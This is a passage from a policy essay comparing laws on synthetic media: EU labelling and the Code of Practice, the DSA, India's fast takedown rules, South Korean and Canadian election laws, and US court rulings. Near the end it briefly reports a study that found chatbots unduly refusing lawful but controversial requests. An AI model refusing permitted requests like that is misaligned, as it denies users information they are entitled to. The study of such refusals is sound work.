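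A newspaper uses AI to write an article about a town council's decision, and an editor approves it. The AI provider must mark the text, but the newspaper need not tell its readers that AI wrote it. For this exception, the European Commission expects the editor to examine the substance and at least check the facts, not just check the spelling or glance over the article. If someone then uses AI to change the substance of the approved text, the exception no longer applies and the newspaper must label the article. The exception covers only text, so a deepfake that illustrates the article needs its own label even if the editor has checked it carefully.

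This exception complicates the original argument that people should know what is artificial so that they can decide what to trust. They still have that reason to know after an editor has approved an article. The law relies here on somebody answering for the article rather than on disclosure, as newspapers have always answered for work by unnamed staff. That is a reasonable way to protect readers against errors, but it does not tell them whether AI was used.

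A lighter rule applies to the comedy show's deepfake of the finance minister juggling banknotes because it is evident satire. The show may put the disclosure in the opening credits or beside the video player instead of over the minister's face. The provider of the video tool must still add a machine-readable mark. If viewers could mistake the clip for news, the ordinary labelling rule applies instead. The Commission says that rule also prevails when a work is both informative and creative. A weakness of the lighter rule is that someone can repost a short excerpt without the credits and may have no duty to label it.

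Last, suppose that two days before an election a recording appears in which a candidate seems to admit to buying votes. The candidate never said it, and somebody made it with a voice-cloning tool. The tool's provider should have marked the file. What else the law requires depends on who made the recording:

- A campaign agency that makes and publishes the recording has to disclose that it is artificial. Under the Code of Practice, it would do this with a short spoken notice at the start.
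- A private person who posts it for political reasons, without pay, has no duty under the AI Act to label it.
- A criminal or foreign agent who makes it to deceive voters is unlikely to label it, whatever the law requires.

Article 50 does not require anyone to take the recording down in any of these cases, though the recording may still be unlawful under, for example, national rules on defamation or elections. A label would defeat the purpose of the fake, so the duty to label matters here mostly as a ground for punishing an agency that left the label out, and the punishment may come after the election.

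### The Code of Practice

Article 50 doesn't specify what a robust mark is or where a label should go. The Code of Practice of 10 June 2026 supplies much of this detail. Six independent experts led the drafting, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page reports that more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and governments took part. The Code has one section for providers and another for deployers. An organisation can sign either or both, but it can't choose individual commitments within a section.

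Providers who sign commit to at least two layers of marking for images, audio, video and document files that can carry metadata. One is digitally signed metadata recording that AI made or altered the content. The other is a watermark that people can't perceive, which should survive if someone strips the metadata. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, can't carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 English words) needs neither, because current methods can't mark it reliably.

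Signatories must also offer a way to check content for their marks, generally for free. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. Providers must delete submitted content as soon as the check is complete. Because the results can mislead, they may restrict detectors for text watermarks to verified experts, such as journalists, researchers and regulators. Ordinary readers may therefore be unable to use these detectors to check whether AI wrote a paragraph.

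The Code also protects the privacy of people who request content. Logging outputs is optional, and Bontcheva and colleagues state that the clause on logging creates no general commitment to keep users' prompts. The Code encourages providers to record the name of the AI system and the time of creation, but to leave out privacy-sensitive information.

Deployers who sign commit to using an icon built around the letters "AI" that people can notice without clicking. They may use a free EU icon or an equivalent of their own. In a video, the icon appears at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that people who start late or see only a clip may also notice it. In user tests in several member states, icons with an explicit word such as "modified" were clearer than those without one. Organisations that rely on the editorial exception must have a policy for human review and publish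 contact details for whoever is responsible. News media may use their existing editorial procedures.

Companies must comply with Article 50 whether or not they sign the Code. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the Act is binding, the Commission's guidelines interpret it but are not binding, and signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, though it isn't conclusive proof. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) page confirms that signing is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it complies, may have to compare its methods with those in the Code, and can expect more questions from the authorities. The authorities are therefore likely to end up judging all companies against the Code, including those that haven't signed it.

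The Commission could give the Code this role only after approving it. Morais Leitão (2026), a Portuguese law firm, reports that the Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July and that the AI Board, which represents the member states, agreed the next day. If the Commission had found the Code inadequate, it could have imposed its own common rules.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 on 18 November, 103 of them for the providers' section and 219 for the deployers', so 56 signed both. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Lufthansa, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites have signed too. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is not on the list, and neither are DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance. These four companies still have to comply with Article 50 if they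 offer AI systems in the EU.

The long list of signatories shows that signing is attractive, but not that the marks work. Garina points out that no common benchmarks exist yet, so providers will at first test their own methods. Garina also finds little detail on how satirists should disclose deepfakes, or on when ordinary editing becomes a deepfake. Cautious publishers may therefore label everything, which would make the labels less informative.

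### Penalties and dates

A company that breaches Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. A large firm with a turnover of €2 billion could face a fine of up to €60 million, while a start-up with a turnover of €4 million could face one of up to €120,000. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000.

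National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of other products, do most of the enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines, and systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Anyone who suspects a breach may complain to the authorities.

The duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) reported the change that morning. The "for companies" in its title is roughly accurate, because private individuals are exempt. The EU delayed one duty through the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments adopted shortly before the deadline. Providers of systems already on the market were given until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output.

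The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* page shows how limited this grace period was. A chatbot launched in 2025 had to identify itself as AI from August, though the provider could leave its answers unmarked until December. A new image generator launched in September had to mark its pictures from launch. Deployers got no extra time, so an advertising agency had to label its deepfakes from August even if the tool it used was not yet marking them. Nobody has to label deepfakes made before August, but an AI-written article from July that a website first publishes in September needs a label unless the editorial exception applies.

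The grace period has now ended. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, a short news item of 2 December, reports that the marking duties apply and that bans on two more kinds of AI practice took effect at the same time. Its wording suggests that deployers' duties also began that day, but those had applied since August. The final deadline passed only days ago, so it is too early to know how many older systems missed it or how strictly the authorities will enforce the rules.

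### The Digital Services Act and lawful content

Article 50 mostly does what its defenders claim, which is to inform people without restricting the content. But the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online platforms, also covers synthetic media, and it gives services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU duties that go beyond informing people.

Under Article 34 of the DSA, very large platforms and search engines must look for "systemic risks" from their services. One category is illegal content, and another is any actual or foreseeable negative effect on civic discourse or elections. The European Commission says this includes the effects of disinformation and AI-made content. The law defines the second category by the content's effect rather than its legality, so a legal video can still be part of a risk that the platform has to address.

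Article 35 then requires the platform to reduce the risks it has found, using reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. One measure it lists is putting prominent marks on deepfakes. This measure is broader than the labelling duty in the AI Act, because it covers realistic fakes made with any technology, whoever made them. The platform might therefore label a deepfake that the AI Act allows the unpaid partisan to post without a label.

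Other measures on the list go further, such as changing the platform's moderation rules, its advertising or the algorithm that recommends posts. Suppose the fake recording of the candidate is lawful in the country concerned and spreading quickly. The platform could attach a notice, stop recommending the recording or delete it under its own terms of use. The DSA doesn't require any particular one of these, but the platform has to explain its choices to the Commission and to independent auditors. It also risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover if its measures are inadequate, so it has a reason to do more than add a label.

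Machine-readable marks connect the two laws. The Commission expects them to help large platforms detect AI-made content and label it for viewers, and so reduce the risk of disinformation. But a platform can also use the marks to rank content. If it decided that AI-made political videos were generally risky, it could show all of them to fewer people, including the accurate ones. Neither law requires this, but the marks would make it easier.

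Critics call these risk duties indirect censorship. Commission officials have replied that nothing in the DSA requires a platform to remove lawful content. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50 list protecting free expression among the aims of transparency. The DSA also counts harm to freedom of expression as a systemic risk, so a platform that suppresses too much lawful speech could be in breach too.

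The reply is correct about removal, and this is a real difference from China. It is less convincing about reach, because a post that the platform no longer recommends is still online but may be seen by few people. The Commission itself also supervises how the largest platforms meet their risk duties. It never has to call a particular video false, but it judges whether a platform has done enough about disinformation, which is hard to do without some view of what disinformation is.

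Article 17 of the DSA requires a platform to tell a user, with reasons, when it demotes their post because it considers the post illegal or contrary to its terms. The user can then challenge the decision. The platform does not have to notify the people who would otherwise have seen the post.

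## India and other states that join labels to fast removal

India's rules of February 2026 use labels to tell people when a video is synthetic, and removal deadlines of two or three hours to get some videos taken down before many people have seen them. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) wrote the rules as amendments to the IT Rules of 2021, which set out what online services must do about content that their users post.

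### The case for speed

A label helps viewers decide whether to believe a video, but it does little for a woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic clip, since the clip humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake. *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026), by WITNESS, a human rights group that works with video evidence, opposes the rules but accepts that intimate images and child abuse material call for swift action, because every view adds to the harm.

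Officials extend the argument to fakes about public events. MeitY's FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, mentions fabricated recordings of riots, attacks and election violence, which could plausibly do their damage within hours. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) reports that officials considered the previous 36-hour deadline for obeying a removal order too slow once content had gone viral. Their case would be stronger with figures on how much of a fake's audience sees it in the first three hours and how much in the next 33.

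Courts are slower still. In one of the current lawsuits against the rules, the petitioner filed on 25 November 2026, and on 3 December the court postponed the case until 18 January. A victim who had to wait that long for an order would gain little from it. But court delay is also an argument against fast removal, because someone who wants a court to restore a wrongly deleted post has to wait too.

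The government recognises that synthetic media have legitimate uses. *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, an explainer on the government information portal Vikaspedia, lists benefits such as local-language content and tools for people with disabilities. Jitin Prasada, a junior minister, told parliament in August that labels and traceable metadata let users recognise permitted AI content, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

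### What the February 2026 rules require

MeitY published the rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They apply to "synthetically generated information", which means audio, images or video, made or altered with a computer, that show a person or event and that people are likely to take as real. *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (Nanda, 2026) quotes the full definition, which doesn't mention AI, so a convincing fake made by hand in an ordinary editing program should also count.

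The definition covers the comedy show's lifelike video of the finance minister juggling banknotes but not the chatbot's sentence about her budget speech, because the definition excludes text.

The rules also exclude three kinds of ordinary work:

- routine editing in good faith, such as cropping a picture or reducing noise
- documents, teaching materials and research, unless they create a false record
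- translation, subtitles and other aids to access or clarity that leave the substance alone

The remaining content is either forbidden or must be labelled. A service that lets people make or share synthetic media must use technical measures to block content that breaks any Indian law. The rules specifically list sexual and privacy-invading material, false documents, content about obtaining or making weapons and explosives, and depictions that misrepresent a person or event in a way likely to deceive. Nanda objects that this last category requires no proof of harm and that satire can also be realistic. The juggling video is probably lawful because its notice makes deception unlikely, but the rules contain no express exemption for parody that the comedy show could rely on.

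Law Web's *India Just Drew a Red Line on Deepfakes* (2026) explains that permitted synthetic media must carry a prominent visible label or, for audio, a notice at the start. Where technically feasible, the file must also contain permanent metadata with a unique identifier for the service that made or altered it. Services may not help users remove these marks, so MeitY rules out buttons such as "export without metadata".

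According to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026), platforms with more than 5 million registered users in India have further duties. Before publishing a post, they must ask the user whether it is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the post if either the user or the check identifies it as synthetic.

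The main sanction is the loss of legal immunity. Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects an intermediary, meaning a service that carries other people's content, from liability for what its users post, provided it exercises due diligence. A large platform fails that condition by definition if it knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act on synthetic content that breaks the rules. Without immunity, the company can be sued or prosecuted over users' posts. Under the rules, removing content in compliance with them does not endanger immunity, which strengthens the incentive to remove too much.

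A service may also suspend an offending user's account, report certain crimes to the authorities and, in accordance with the law, disclose the user's identity to a victim who complains.

Finally, MeitY shortened the deadlines. Bar and Bench (2026), a legal news site, sets out the old and new limits:

| What the service receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A removal order from a court or an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
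| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation, including morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints that ask for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The two-hour deadline is the one most clearly designed for victims, who can start it without involving an official. The three-hour deadline applies to all unlawful content, whether or not it was made with AI. An official could use it against a written post or an authentic photograph, or against the false caption on the minister's footage if the caption broke some law. CCIA, a technology trade association, complains in *India’s 2026 AI- and Content-Related Amendments to IT Rules* (2026) that the draft published for consultation in October 2025 dealt mainly with synthetic media and didn't contain these wider changes. The three-hour deadline therefore covers far more than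 the deepfakes and intimate images that are largely used to justify fast removal.

### One video, from order to removal

Suppose a passer-by films police officers beating a street vendor and posts the video on a large platform. The footage is genuine, but a senior police officer believes it is AI-generated.

1. **Posting.** The passer-by declares that the video is not synthetic. The platform's software agrees, and the video appears without a label. If the software had made a mistake here, viewers would have seen an AI label on real footage.
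2. **The order.** An officer of at least the rank of deputy inspector general signs a notice that identifies the video and gives legal reasons for removing it. The officer could catch the error by asking for the original file, but does not have to.
3. **11:00.** The notice reaches the platform, probably through Sahyog, a government website that sends such notices to companies.
4. **11:00 to 14:00.** The platform's staff can watch the video and run more tests. They can also question the order, but the rules have no procedure for pausing the deadline while they wait for an answer. If they refuse and turn out to be wrong, they put the company's immunity at risk.
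5. **14:00.** The platform blocks the video in India. Its software then looks for identical copies and blocks those too.
6. **Afterwards.** The passer-by can complain to the platform's grievance officer, who has seven days to respond, and then appeal to a forum set up by the central government. A petition to a High Court is also possible.

Only the official who wants the video removed and a company with a reason to comply can catch the mistake before the removal. The passer-by, who knows where the video came from, has no role until afterwards. WITNESS points out that the new rules don't even require anyone to tell users about a removal or give them a way to contest it.

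The government can point to an appeal forum, as Prasada did in parliament, but IANS describes it as a place to challenge platforms' decisions. Here the platform only obeyed an order, so it isn't obvious what the forum could find wrong with its decision. In 2025 MeitY introduced a monthly review of removal notices by a senior civil servant, which might catch the error, but by then the video would have lost much of its news value.

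### When software looks for copies

The search for copies follows from a change to Rule 4(4). Large platforms previously had to "endeavour" to use automated tools against certain content. They must now use them to block anything "exactly identical" to material they have already removed under an order (Sinha, 2026, *India’s Opposition Party Takes Meta’s Automated Takedowns to Court*). One order can therefore start a search of a whole platform. *What is Modi’s automated takedown law* (Vengattil and Kalra, 2026) links this to a sudden increase in Meta's figures.

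Meta restricted 41,357 items in India under local law in the second half of 2025 and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026, more than 130 times as many. Only Indonesia had more. Sinha reports that the two countries accounted for about 96% of the 27.1 million items Meta restricted under local laws worldwide. Meta attributes the increase in India to automated detection of identical copies, not to more orders. If so, the figure doesn't represent millions of separate official decisions. It also doesn't show how many of the items were synthetic or deceptive.

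Some of the blocked posts were plainly harmless. The youth wing of the Congress party, the main national opposition, is suing Meta and the government over the blocking of birthday greetings, wedding invitations and tributes that featured the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi. *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name* (Jha, 2026) reports the allegation that Meta uses Gandhi's name and photographs as keywords for blocking. LiveLaw, a legal news site, is challenging the same rule after Instagram took down its videos about Supreme Court proceedings. In the Congress case, Meta has so far made a procedural argument, that the youth wing should have gone to the company's grievance officer first (*Youth Congress should approach grievance officer over Rahul Gandhi-related posts*, Hindustan Times, 2026).

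Meta could be right about identical copies and still have blocked lawful posts. If an official orders the removal of a post containing a certain photograph of Gandhi, software that compares only pictures will also block a birthday greeting with the same photograph. This explanation is a guess, and it wouldn't explain any blocks based on Gandhi's name alone. But "exactly identical" is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the same picture can appear in both unlawful and lawful posts.

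### How India arrived at these rules

The Information Technology Act gives officials two ways to have content removed. Section 69A lets the central government block content on limited grounds, such as sovereignty and public order. The Supreme Court upheld that power in 2015, in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India*, because it came with safeguards, including written reasons and a chance for the affected person to respond. Under Section 79(3)(b), a platform loses its immunity if it doesn't remove unlawful content after official notice. This route can cover breaches of any law and has fewer safeguards.

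In 2023 the government authorised many national and state agencies, including the police, to use the second route. In 2024 it opened Sahyog to deliver their notices. Officials used Sahyog for about 298,000 web addresses between March and July 2026, almost 2,000 a day, and Sinha reports that 82% came from state authorities. A single civil servant can make the decision. In May 2026, for example, the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting (2026) authorised its joint secretary for films to issue notices about unlawful content under the film law.

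In an April 2023 amendment, the government also provided for an official fact-check unit to identify "fake, false or misleading" content about the central government's own business. Platforms that left such content up would have risked losing their immunity. The comedian Kunal Kamra and others challenged the amendment, and the Supreme Court suspended the unit in March 2024. The Bombay High Court struck the provision down that September. Two of its judges had disagreed, and a third found the provision unconstitutional, partly because its terms were vague.

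In March 2024, MeitY issued an advisory telling platforms to ensure that their AI models did not let users share unlawful content. Its first version also told companies to get government permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to the Indian public. The ministry dropped this requirement two weeks later, after the industry objected. The advisory dealt with what a model could produce, whereas the 2026 rules mostly deal with the services that make synthetic media available and spread it.

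MeitY's consultation draft of October 2025 would have required visible labels to cover 10% of an image. The final rules dropped that requirement and no longer applied to text, but they added the clause on disclosing users' identities. Within three weeks, MeitY (2026) corrected references in the final rules that named the code of criminal procedure without the penal code.

A draft second amendment followed in spring 2026 and was open for comment until 29 April. Human Rights Watch (2026) explains that people who comment on current affairs would have to meet the same code of ethics as news publishers, and that platforms would have to follow the government's advisories, guidelines and standard procedures to keep their immunity. An advisory like the one on AI models could then become binding in practice without a new law or a further amendment.

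### The critics and the government's replies

The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, objects mainly to Sahyog. In a passage that Human Rights Watch quotes, it calls the route "procedurally simpler, faster" than formal blocking, but notes that it lacks hearings, independent review and public disclosure. The government's reply, MeitY's *Government notifies amendments to Rule 3(1)(d) of the IT Rules, 2021* (2025), presents that year's changes as making removal transparent, proportionate and accountable. The changes allow only senior officers to issue notices and require them to give reasons.

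Those are improvements, but the reviewers are part of the same government that issues the orders, and outsiders still struggle to see the orders. *Delimitation bill posts to book cover* (Surya, 2026) reports that a freedom-of-information request about Sahyog notices went unanswered, and that only one police station replied to questions sent to the Delhi police.

SFLC.in, an Indian group that gives legal help on digital rights, accepts more of the government's argument than some critics do. In *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026), it agrees that synthetic media cause harms that need attention, and it welcomes the exclusion of text and the distinction between lawful and unlawful content. But it objects to giving platforms the same short deadline for general violations of every kind, because this leaves no time for a person to review them. The officials' point about viral content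 is a persuasive reply to this objection in the case of a faked riot, but much less so for an old article that someone considers defamatory.

SFLC.in also worries about the clause on disclosing users' identities, because the rules set no procedure for it. A politician's supporter could pose as the representative of a deepfake's victim to find out who runs a satirical account. The government states on Vikaspedia that disclosure must follow due process and legal requirements, but the rules don't require a court order or a warning to the user, both of which WITNESS recommends.

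WITNESS's main technical objection is to the requirement that platforms check users' declarations. In its tests, detection tools gave inconsistent results across file types and contexts, so platforms may label real evidence as synthetic and miss good fakes. MeitY replies that platforms need only take "reasonable and appropriate" measures. Prasada also pointed to research projects at the Indian Institutes of Technology, including one to detect cloned voices in real time. This work may produce better tools, but platforms have had to make these checks since February.

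Human Rights Watch objects more to how officials have used their powers than to the details of the rules. It says the government has cited fake news and hate speech to justify its rules but has used them "to target dissent". Since February, X has told scores of users that it had blocked their posts in India. Many of the posts were satire or came from opposition politicians. In July, Instagram made the account of the Cockroach Janta Party, a satirical protest movement, temporarily unavailable in India after a large demonstration. Iyer (2026) reports in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns* that the party's founder blamed Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

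The government generally replies that it seeks an "Open, Safe & Trusted Internet" and that its orders concern unlawful content. It could answer the criticism better by publishing the orders, with personal details removed, so that outsiders could count how many concerned deepfakes and how many ridicule of the prime minister.

### South Korea and Canada draw narrower lines

Since January 2024, South Korea's Public Official Election Act has banned making or spreading realistic AI-made audio, images or video for election campaigning in the 90 days before a vote. Offenders face up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won. Before the 90 days begin, such material is allowed with a label.

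Under this ban, as under the EU's disclosure rules, officials mostly don't have to decide whether a clip is false. But the ban also covers honest material, such as a clearly labelled video of a candidate's own AI double reading the party's programme. Indian law would allow that video because it is labelled.

South Korea relies on disclosure for everyday AI output. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires AI companies to tell users when a service uses generative AI and to label what it produces, with a clear notice on deepfakes. Artistic works may carry the notice in a form that doesn't spoil them. The maximum fine is 30 million won, and the government promised at least a year without fines while companies adapt. WITNESS credits the country with an effective response to AI-made intimate images, using targeted criminal laws and dedicated enforcement instead of screening everything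 before publication. If that is right, India could protect victims of such images without asking platforms to filter for every kind of illegal content.

Canada's Strong and Free Elections Act, which the government introduced in 2026, targets sophisticated deepfakes of political figures. Other people would have to rely on other laws for protection. The Act exempts parody, so the comedy show could rely on that exemption for its video of the juggling finance minister, whereas in India it would have to argue that the video was unlikely to deceive. Somebody must still decide what counts as parody, and people who make malicious fakes can claim that almost anything is a joke.

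### The regimes side by side

| Regime | Stated harm | Main duty | Who decides | Sanction | Appeal or complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Fraud, disinformation, threats to security and social stability | Label and trace AI content, verify users, block prohibited subjects | Regulators and police, with companies screening first | Removal, closed accounts, action against AI products, police penalties | Complaint to the provider or the authorities |
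| EU, AI Act (Article 50) | Impersonation, fraud, manipulation | Disclose AI systems, mark AI output, label deepfakes and some published text | National authorities, or the AI Office for some systems | Fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Courts |
| EU, Digital Services Act | Illegal content, harm to elections and public debate | Largest platforms must assess and reduce risks | Platforms, under Commission supervision | Fines up to 6% of turnover | Users can challenge platforms' decisions; platforms can go to court |
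| India, IT Rules | Impersonation, intimate images, misinformation that threatens public order | Label synthetic media, block unlawful kinds, obey removal orders within three hours | Courts and authorised officials; platforms for users' complaints | Loss of legal immunity | Grievance officer, central appeal forum, High Court |
| South Korea, election law | Deception of voters | No realistic AI campaign material in the last 90 days | Election commissions and courts | Up to seven years in prison or a 50 million won fine | Courts |
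| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Confusion about what AI made | Tell users about generative AI and label its output | Science ministry | Fines up to 30 million won | Objection, then court |
| Canada, Strong and Free Elections Act | Deception about political figures | No sophisticated deepfakes of them, except parody | Elections commissioner and courts | Penalties under election law | Courts |

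## The case against state mandates

Critics of India's rules mostly object to missing safeguards, such as hearings and independent review. American free-expression groups often object to the state having this power at all. They argue that officials have their own interest in what counts as false, that companies under threat of punishment delete too much, that users have rights of their own, and that older laws already cover the worst deepfakes. Some of them also think governments exaggerate the danger, as Mike Masnick does on Techdirt's *deepfakes* page, but the argument does not depend on that claim.

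### Officials as judges of falsehood

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI copy of Kamala Harris's voice calls her incompetent. The title included the word "parody". Elon Musk reposted the video, which gained more than 100 million views. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California and a member of Harris's party, said it should be illegal, and within two months he signed two laws on election deepfakes. *Answering Brief of Appellees* (2026), filed by Alliance Defending Freedom lawyers on Kohls's side, recounts these events. Kohls sued minutes after Newsom signed, according to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents him.

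Critics argue that politicians who can restrict falsehoods will pay more attention to some falsehoods than to others. One of the two California laws, AB 2839, covered deceptive content likely to harm a candidate's prospects but not content likely to improve them. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe could break the law, but a fake video of the same candidate rescuing a child would not. The Liberty Justice Center (2026), which filed a brief against the other law, AB 2655, wants courts to stop the government from becoming "the arbiter of truth in political debate".

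Much of the evidence for this worry comes from older laws against "fake news". In *Chilling Legislation*, a 2023 study of how such laws affect press freedom, Gabrielle Lim and Samantha Bradshaw found that 78 countries passed laws against false information between 2011 and 2022. Abbas and colleagues found in a newer survey that many such laws allow fines or prison terms. The Committee to Protect Journalists, a press-freedom group, counted 9 journalists in prison on false-news charges in 2016, 28 in 2018 and 34 in 2020.

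Malaysia's Anti-Fake News Act of 2018 shows how a law against false claims can be used to punish criticism of the state. Within weeks, a court convicted a Danish visitor who had claimed in a video that the police took 50 minutes to respond to a shooting. The police said they took eight. The claim may well have been false, but it was also a complaint about the police, who could have answered it by publishing their records. Parliament repealed the Act the following year.

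These counts don't prove that the laws caused the imprisonments. Most of the journalists in the Committee's 2020 census faced charges such as terrorism, so governments that wanted to jail reporters had other ways to do it. The counts are also weak evidence about countries where independent judges hear such cases.

Supporters of regulation can answer that judges already decide what is false in cases of defamation, fraud and perjury. A law could leave the decision to a court and cover only facts with a settled answer, such as the date of an election. And if the state stays out, the platform's owner decides. Musk owns X, where he shared Kohls's video without the parody label, and voters cannot remove him. These are good answers to the claim that the state should never judge truth, but they are a weaker defense of rules like India's three-hour deadline, under which a platform must obey an official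 before any court has considered the case.

### Why companies remove too much

A company can remove too much lawful content even if it is neither timid nor politically biased. Suppose a user reports a video and the platform can't tell whether it is unlawful. If leaving up an unlawful video would cost the company *L* and deleting a lawful one would cost it *C*, deletion has the lower expected cost whenever the chance that the video is unlawful is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *L*).

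If a lawsuit costs a company $20,000 and an annoyed user costs it $50, the company saves money by deleting any video with more than about a 0.25% chance of being unlawful. For videos with a 1% chance, that means deleting about 99 lawful ones for each unlawful one. Short deadlines like India's make this worse.

California's AB 2655 would have required large platforms to respond within 36 hours when someone reported a deceptive election video, and to remove or label the video within 72 hours. Staff would have had to know who was a candidate and what each candidate had really said, and California had at least 866 candidates for 2026. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, the law contained no penalty for deleting too much. The American Civil Liberties Union warned legislators that platforms would censor out of caution, and the judge who blocked the law agreed.

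The lawyers for Rumble, a video platform, overstate their case in places. They stress that its users upload 12,000 hours of material a day, but Rumble had to review a video only after someone reported it. They also write as if Rumble had 36 hours to decide on removal, when the law allowed 72. A platform broke the removal rule only if it knew that the content was covered or recklessly disregarded that fact. Candidates and prosecutors could ask for a court order but not for damages, so *L* consisted mainly of legal costs. Any estimate of how much Rumble would have deleted is still a prediction, because California has agreed not to enforce the law while the court's judgment stands.

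Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects American platforms from most liability for what users post, whether or not they remove it. Indian platforms lack this defence. But even an American platform that is sure to win may have to pay for a long case. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in a case against Meta that a company cannot immediately appeal a ruling that denies it this protection. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, argues that this will make platforms fight long and costly lawsuits. If so, *L* has risen even for lawful posts.

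Regulators could also make wrongful deletion expensive. If the user in the example could claim $5,000 for a wrongly deleted video, the threshold would rise from 0.25% to about 20%. Some existing rules follow this idea. The EU's Digital Services Act counts harm to free expression among the risks that large platforms must reduce, and China's testing standard limits how often a model may refuse harmless questions. But few people will sue over a deleted joke, and those who would have enjoyed it never learn that it existed.

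### The rights of listeners and users

FIRE shares Aswad's view that free expression includes a right to obtain information. On this view, a rule that stops a model from drawing a cartoon of a president affects both the person who asked for it and everyone who might have seen it. AI also lets people without money or skill make things that once required a studio, so limits on AI probably affect them most.

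A law can discourage speech without punishing anyone. Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who joined the challenge to both state laws, wanted to repost Kohls's video and AI images of Donald Trump running from the police. Her lawyers say AB 2655 stopped her, although it imposed duties only on platforms. AB 2839 threatened her more directly because it allowed suits against people who republished banned content.

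Majority opinion is weak protection for controversial AI outputs. FIRE describes a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in every country surveyed supported letting AI generate content that might offend religious beliefs or insult the national flag, even though most democracies protect such speech.

One reply is that a right to receive information doesn't obviously include a right to receive forgeries, and that a label gives viewers more information. The people shown in deepfakes also have rights. A more awkward reply is that companies restrict a good deal of lawful speech without a state order.

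*That Violates My Policies* (2025), by the Future of Free Speech, a group based at Vanderbilt University, ranks the AI laws of the United States, the European Union, China, India, Brazil and South Korea by how well they protect expression. It also tests models from eight providers, including OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, on lawful but controversial requests. According to the group's press release, *New Report* (2025), the question is whether a chatbot responds to such prompts or dodges them.

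It makes sense to study laws and companies separately, because a chatbot's refusal may come from either. In February 2024, the group found that vague and overly broad company policies often led six leading systems to restrict speech unduly. A right against the state would not have helped users then. By April 2025 some models had become more open, and companies can loosen their policies without a change in the law. The ranking of countries is also limited, because its scores for legislation depend on what the group's experts think free expression requires.

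### What existing law already covers

Critics of state mandates see existing laws against fraud, defamation and impersonation as a better answer to deepfakes than a new law. These laws predate AI voice cloning but generally apply whatever tool the offender used. Most require proof of harm or intent, so they don't cover jokes.

The $6 million fine over robocalls that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice supports both sides. The calls told people not to vote in New Hampshire's 2024 primary. Existing law was enough to punish the consultant responsible, but the fine came after the vote. A lawsuit is even slower, costs more than many victims can afford, and is of little use if nobody can identify the person who made the fake.

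Existing law looks least adequate for intimate images. In May 2026, Minnesota banned AI "nudification", the use of AI to make a clothed person appear naked, with the support of 197 of the 198 legislators who voted. The ban is aimed at the company that offers the technology, which conflicts with the view that harm lies only in how people use a tool, but that view is hard to maintain when a feature's usual purpose is to undress people without their consent. A guest on MPR News (2026) thought the ban was easier to defend than California's election laws because it doesn't touch political speech.

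xAI, which makes Grok, sued five days before the ban took effect. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) reports that the court twice refused to suspend it. The passage that the office quotes from the later ruling concerns xAI's delay in suing, which the judge took as a sign that the company faced no urgent harm. Refusing a temporary block for that reason leaves open whether the ban is constitutional.

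### How American courts have ruled

The First Amendment to the US Constitution prevents the government from abridging freedom of speech. Judges apply their most demanding test, strict scrutiny, to laws that restrict speech because of its subject or viewpoint. The government must show that it has a compelling interest and that the law is the least restrictive way to serve it.

| Law | Who has duties | Reason for the ruling | Position in late 2026 |
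|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Anyone who distributes the content | Fails strict scrutiny; too vague | Injunction protects the plaintiffs |
| California AB 2655 | Large platforms | Conflicts with Section 230 | Injunction in place, appeal pending |
| Minnesota election deepfake law | Anyone who shares the content | Challengers lacked standing or sued too late | In force |
| Montana SB 25 | People who publish campaign material | Probably fails strict scrutiny | Injunction protects the plaintiffs only |
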